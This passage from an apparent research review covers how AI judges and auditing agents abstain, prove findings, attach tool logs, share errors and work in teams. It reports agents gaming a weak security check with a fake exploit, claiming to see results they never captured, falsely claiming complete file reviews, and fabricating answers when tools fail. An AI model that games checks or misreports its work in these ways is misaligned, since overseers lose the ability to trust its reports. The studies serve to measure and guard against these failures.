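Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, choose the cutoff from the last column. If the evaluator wants an error rate of at most 10%, the cutoff among these four options would be 700 accepted verdicts. Accepting 900 gives an error rate of 9.1%, but the upper limit is above 10%. In their system, an uncertain judge searches the web and tries again with a second cutoff, and abstains only if it is still uncertain. With a permitted error rate of 20%, Qwen3-14B could decide about 45% of cases from one set of trivia questions without a search.

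Strictly speaking, the guarantee holds only for cutoffs fixed in advance. Searching through many cutoffs for the best one weakens it, so Badshah and colleagues also report a stricter version that accounts for the search. More importantly, the new inputs must resemble the calibration set. A judge that is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar kind of input will not abstain. If the judge's uncertainty were unrelated to its errors, every row of the table would have an error rate of about 12.7%, and abstaining would only reduce the number of decisions.

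AI judges rarely abstain on their own. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians and nine language models graded answers to 3,800 medical questions as correct or incorrect, and could abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge. The physicians' median abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest. Seven of the nine models abstained on at most 0.51% of answers. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two models that agreed best with the physicians, abstained on none of the 19,000 answers.

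Gemini 3 Flash disagreed with the physicians' consensus on about 12% of the answers in a shared subset, and it gave no sign of which ones these might be. But individual physicians disagreed with their colleagues' consensus about as often when they gave a verdict. Philipp and colleagues measured how often each rater abstained, and they caution that this doesn't show whether abstaining would have caught the errors. The two weakest models abstained most often, on 4.2% and 6.4% of answers, but hardly more on difficult questions than on easy ones.

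Some systems detect weak evidence but still have to give a verdict. *From Evidence to Verdict* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes AIFo, a team of agents that checks whether pictures are AI-generated, using reverse image search, metadata, detectors and a vision-language model. One agent assesses whether the evidence is sufficient and consistent. If it isn't, two others argue for "AI" and "real", and a judge must choose between them. The debate raised accuracy from 96.4% to 97.1%, but a user who sees only the verdict can't tell whether the case was clear or needed a debate.

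### Findings that come with a working proof

An auditor that looks for software bugs can supply a program that triggers the failure, which is better than stating its confidence. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, runs many AI agents in parallel to search the network's code for security flaws. Baxevanis (2026) explains in *The triage is the product* that the foundation's security team accepts a report as a finding only if it includes a self-contained program that reproduces the failure against the real code and runs for someone who didn't write it. Each report must also name the property that should hold and the observable sign that it has failed, such as a crash.

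Even so, the team kept meeting three kinds of false proof:

- The program crashes, but only in a debug build, a version for developers with extra checks. In the version that people actually use, the number simply wraps around and nothing crashes.
- The program builds an internal value by hand and passes it to a function that then fails. No attacker could produce that value, because earlier code rejects every input that would lead to it.
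- A mathematical proof about the code passes the proof checker, but the theorem is trivial or weaker than intended. For instance, one could validly prove that a program is safe for all inputs that are both longer and shorter than ten bytes.

In each case, the proof runs but doesn't show what it was meant to show. The team therefore also checks whether a real attacker could reach the flaw in a normal configuration and what an attack would cost, and a person makes the final decision. Baxevanis doesn't publish acceptance rates, so readers can't tell how many false findings still get through. The agents are also poor at finding bugs that require a sequence of individually valid steps, so the team has the agents suggest sequences for a separate testing program to run.

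Dolan-Gavitt's 2025 Black Hat conference talk, *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, described a stronger form of proof used at the security company XBOW. The testers hide a long random string somewhere an attacker should not be able to read, such as a protected file on the server. If the agent produces the string, ordinary code confirms the match without any AI judgment. The string is practically impossible to guess, so producing it is almost conclusive evidence of access.

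In one example from the talk, an agent claimed to have read a server's password file, but a quoting mistake had made it read the one on its own machine. A string planted only on the server would have exposed the error. XBOW used such checks when it attacked thousands of published web applications, and it had reported 174 vulnerabilities by the time of the talk.

Weaker checks were easier to fool. One asked the agent for a web address that would make a browser display a message, a standard sign that an attacker can run code on someone else's site. The check didn't test the type of address, so the agent supplied one that consisted of the display command itself and never touched the site. Requiring a script that can fetch any named file, rather than accepting any request that returns a password file, lets in fewer false findings but misses more real flaws.

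The random string proves access but not that the access was forbidden, since many home storage systems deliberately let users read any file on the server. Dolan-Gavitt also lists flaws in an application's business rules as hard to confirm automatically, because someone has to know what the rules were meant to be.

Many of the audits that AI systems now perform allow no such proof. Nobody can rerun the moment a photograph was taken, and a grade for tone or helpfulness has no failure to reproduce. A model's description of its secret goal does not prove that the goal exists, since ordinary models can invent one. A program can demonstrate a flaw but not the absence of one, so the reliability of a clean report always depends on how thorough the search was.

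Findings are easier to check in benchmark audits, because an auditor can prove that a grader is faulty by producing a correct solution that the tests reject or an empty one that they accept.

### Tool output attached to the report

When a finding can't be proved, the auditor can at least attach its tools' output. While Gemini was repeating an earlier file's watermark result, users saw only the chatbot's statement of the result. Showing the detector's output for the current file, or that there was none, would have revealed the fault.

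An agent's summary is a poor substitute for a log. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that was checking a flight reservation. It clicked on the page but, according to the log, didn't take the snapshot it needed to see the result. It then reported that it could see the reservation details and created two calendar events marked "confirmed".

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how common this is in work that closely resembles auditing. They asked twelve models to review sets of files, for example to check a billing service for security flaws or vet mathematical proofs. All the files fitted within each model's context window. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in a tool's output.

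| Outcome | Runs (of 1,140) |
|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 366 (32.1%) |
| Missed files and disclosed it | 152 (13.3%) |
| Missed files and didn't mention it | 213 (18.7%) |
| Missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 (35.9%) |

Of the incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file. The unread files probably explain much of that difference, but a reader of the final report would have had no reason to expect a higher miss rate.

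Comparing claims with the record can also correct some errors during a run. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) made agents' tools fail. Depending on the agent, 6–26% of runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. Tools that returned partial data caused the most fabrication, up to 38%, while agents more often admitted failure when a tool refused outright. A monitor that checked the agent's work against the tools' output and told it what to correct reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%.

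An agent's record of its work can be misleading. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes an agent that reports three emails from Alice about a deadline. The agent may not have called the email service, the service may not have returned three emails, or the emails may not be about the deadline. A signed receipt for the call can show whether the service returned three emails, but someone still has to read them to check the subject.

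*Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) points out that a receipt also stays valid when the data behind it is wrong. The paper focuses on formatters, the programs that turn a tool's internal result into the text an agent sees. If a formatter misstates the result, the agent and anyone who checks its report against that text will make the same mistake.

Liang and colleagues found that false evidence made AIFo less accurate. Its accuracy fell from 97.1% to 89.7% when they replaced the reverse image search results with invented ones that pointed to the wrong answer, and to 87.0% when they swapped the metadata of real and AI-generated pictures. In both cases, AIFo did worse with falsified evidence than GPT-4o did without tools, since GPT-4o scored 94.8% on the unaltered test by looking at the pictures alone.

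### Errors that auditors share

Adding more auditors is another common safeguard. It helps to the extent that they make different mistakes, but the safety judges that were almost unanimously wrong about some attacks show that they may not. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express the problem as an effective number of judges. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, then

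effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five small open models, each run with two prompts, gave ten judges with a correlation of ρ = 0.206. Together they provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never provide more information than 1/ρ, or about 4.9, independent judges.

More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, but their errors on one collection had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their average accuracy was 92%, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time.

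Wrong reference labels could explain part of that correlation, because accurate judges would all be marked wrong on the mislabeled items. If 4% of the labels were wrong and the judges' real errors were independent, judges with an apparent accuracy of 92% would still have an error correlation of about 0.43. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of labels barely changed the result for their ten small judges, but a few bad labels would matter less for those judges because they made so many real errors.

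Shared errors can also make a comparison between two AI systems look more certain than it is. In one example, ten judges cast 1,000 votes on 100 pairs of answers. Treating every vote as independent gave a statistically significant difference (z = 2.03), but treating each pair as one observation did not (z = 1.52). In some settings, up to 28% of comparisons changed in this way.

Combining strong and weak judges raised the effective number of independent judges to 3.8, but on the same collection the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the three strong judges. On a harder set of safety questions, the mixed panel was right more often than the strong judges (71.3% against 68.0%). Adding judges for their independence helps only if they are accurate enough.

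The pattern extends beyond judging. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, versus the 33% expected by chance. A judge that shares a model's misconception will mark the model's wrong answer as correct, so judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

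*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote couldn't identify which one.

Using a different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers. The LLM judges repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, and sending one judge's uncertain cases to another brought only small gains.

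New evidence can help more than another opinion on the same evidence. AIFo caught more than 140 AI pictures that GPT-4o had missed, and Liang and colleagues attribute about 64% of these corrections to information from outside the picture. Their test probably favoured such evidence, because half of the AI pictures came from AI art websites, which a reverse image search can recognise.

### Teams of agents as checkers

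Agents can also divide the work and review one another. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether this keeps a team's work safe. In one task, a manager and eight programmers, all copies of the same Claude model, built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told that the program should catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, but meeting both targets was impossible. The researchers scored safety as the share of cases caught.

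Teams usually scored lower than a single agent. For Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the difference was about 59 percentage points. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when they were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety didn't close it either, but a group chat helped some models.

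Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better, though unevenly across models. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements. The table gives the average gain over an ordinary team, before and after a statistical adjustment for whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm and tried to fix it:

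| Arrangement | Gain in cases caught (percentage points) | Gain after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Most of the safety lead's benefit disappears after the adjustment, which suggests the lead helped by making sure someone ran these checks. Srinivasan and colleagues call the problem diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the whole program less often, and when they saw harm, they were more likely to treat it as someone else's task. The document seems instead to have made each agent more cautious.

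The evidence for this explanation comes partly from another AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read the transcripts and recorded whether agents had tested, noticed or tried to fix a problem. It could see each run's final result, which could have biased its findings even though its instructions required quotations from the transcript and warned against reasoning backwards from the result. The same behaviours explained the gap less clearly in a second task, recommending news articles.

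A program can also score higher on safety without being better. One that treated every patient would catch every case, so part of the gain reflects a different choice between safety and cost. These teams were also building software rather than auditing it. The closest evidence on audits comes from Smyth and colleagues, who required some agents to delegate parts of their file reviews to other agents. The delegating teams covered more files, but when they still missed some, a large majority of their final reports were misleading.
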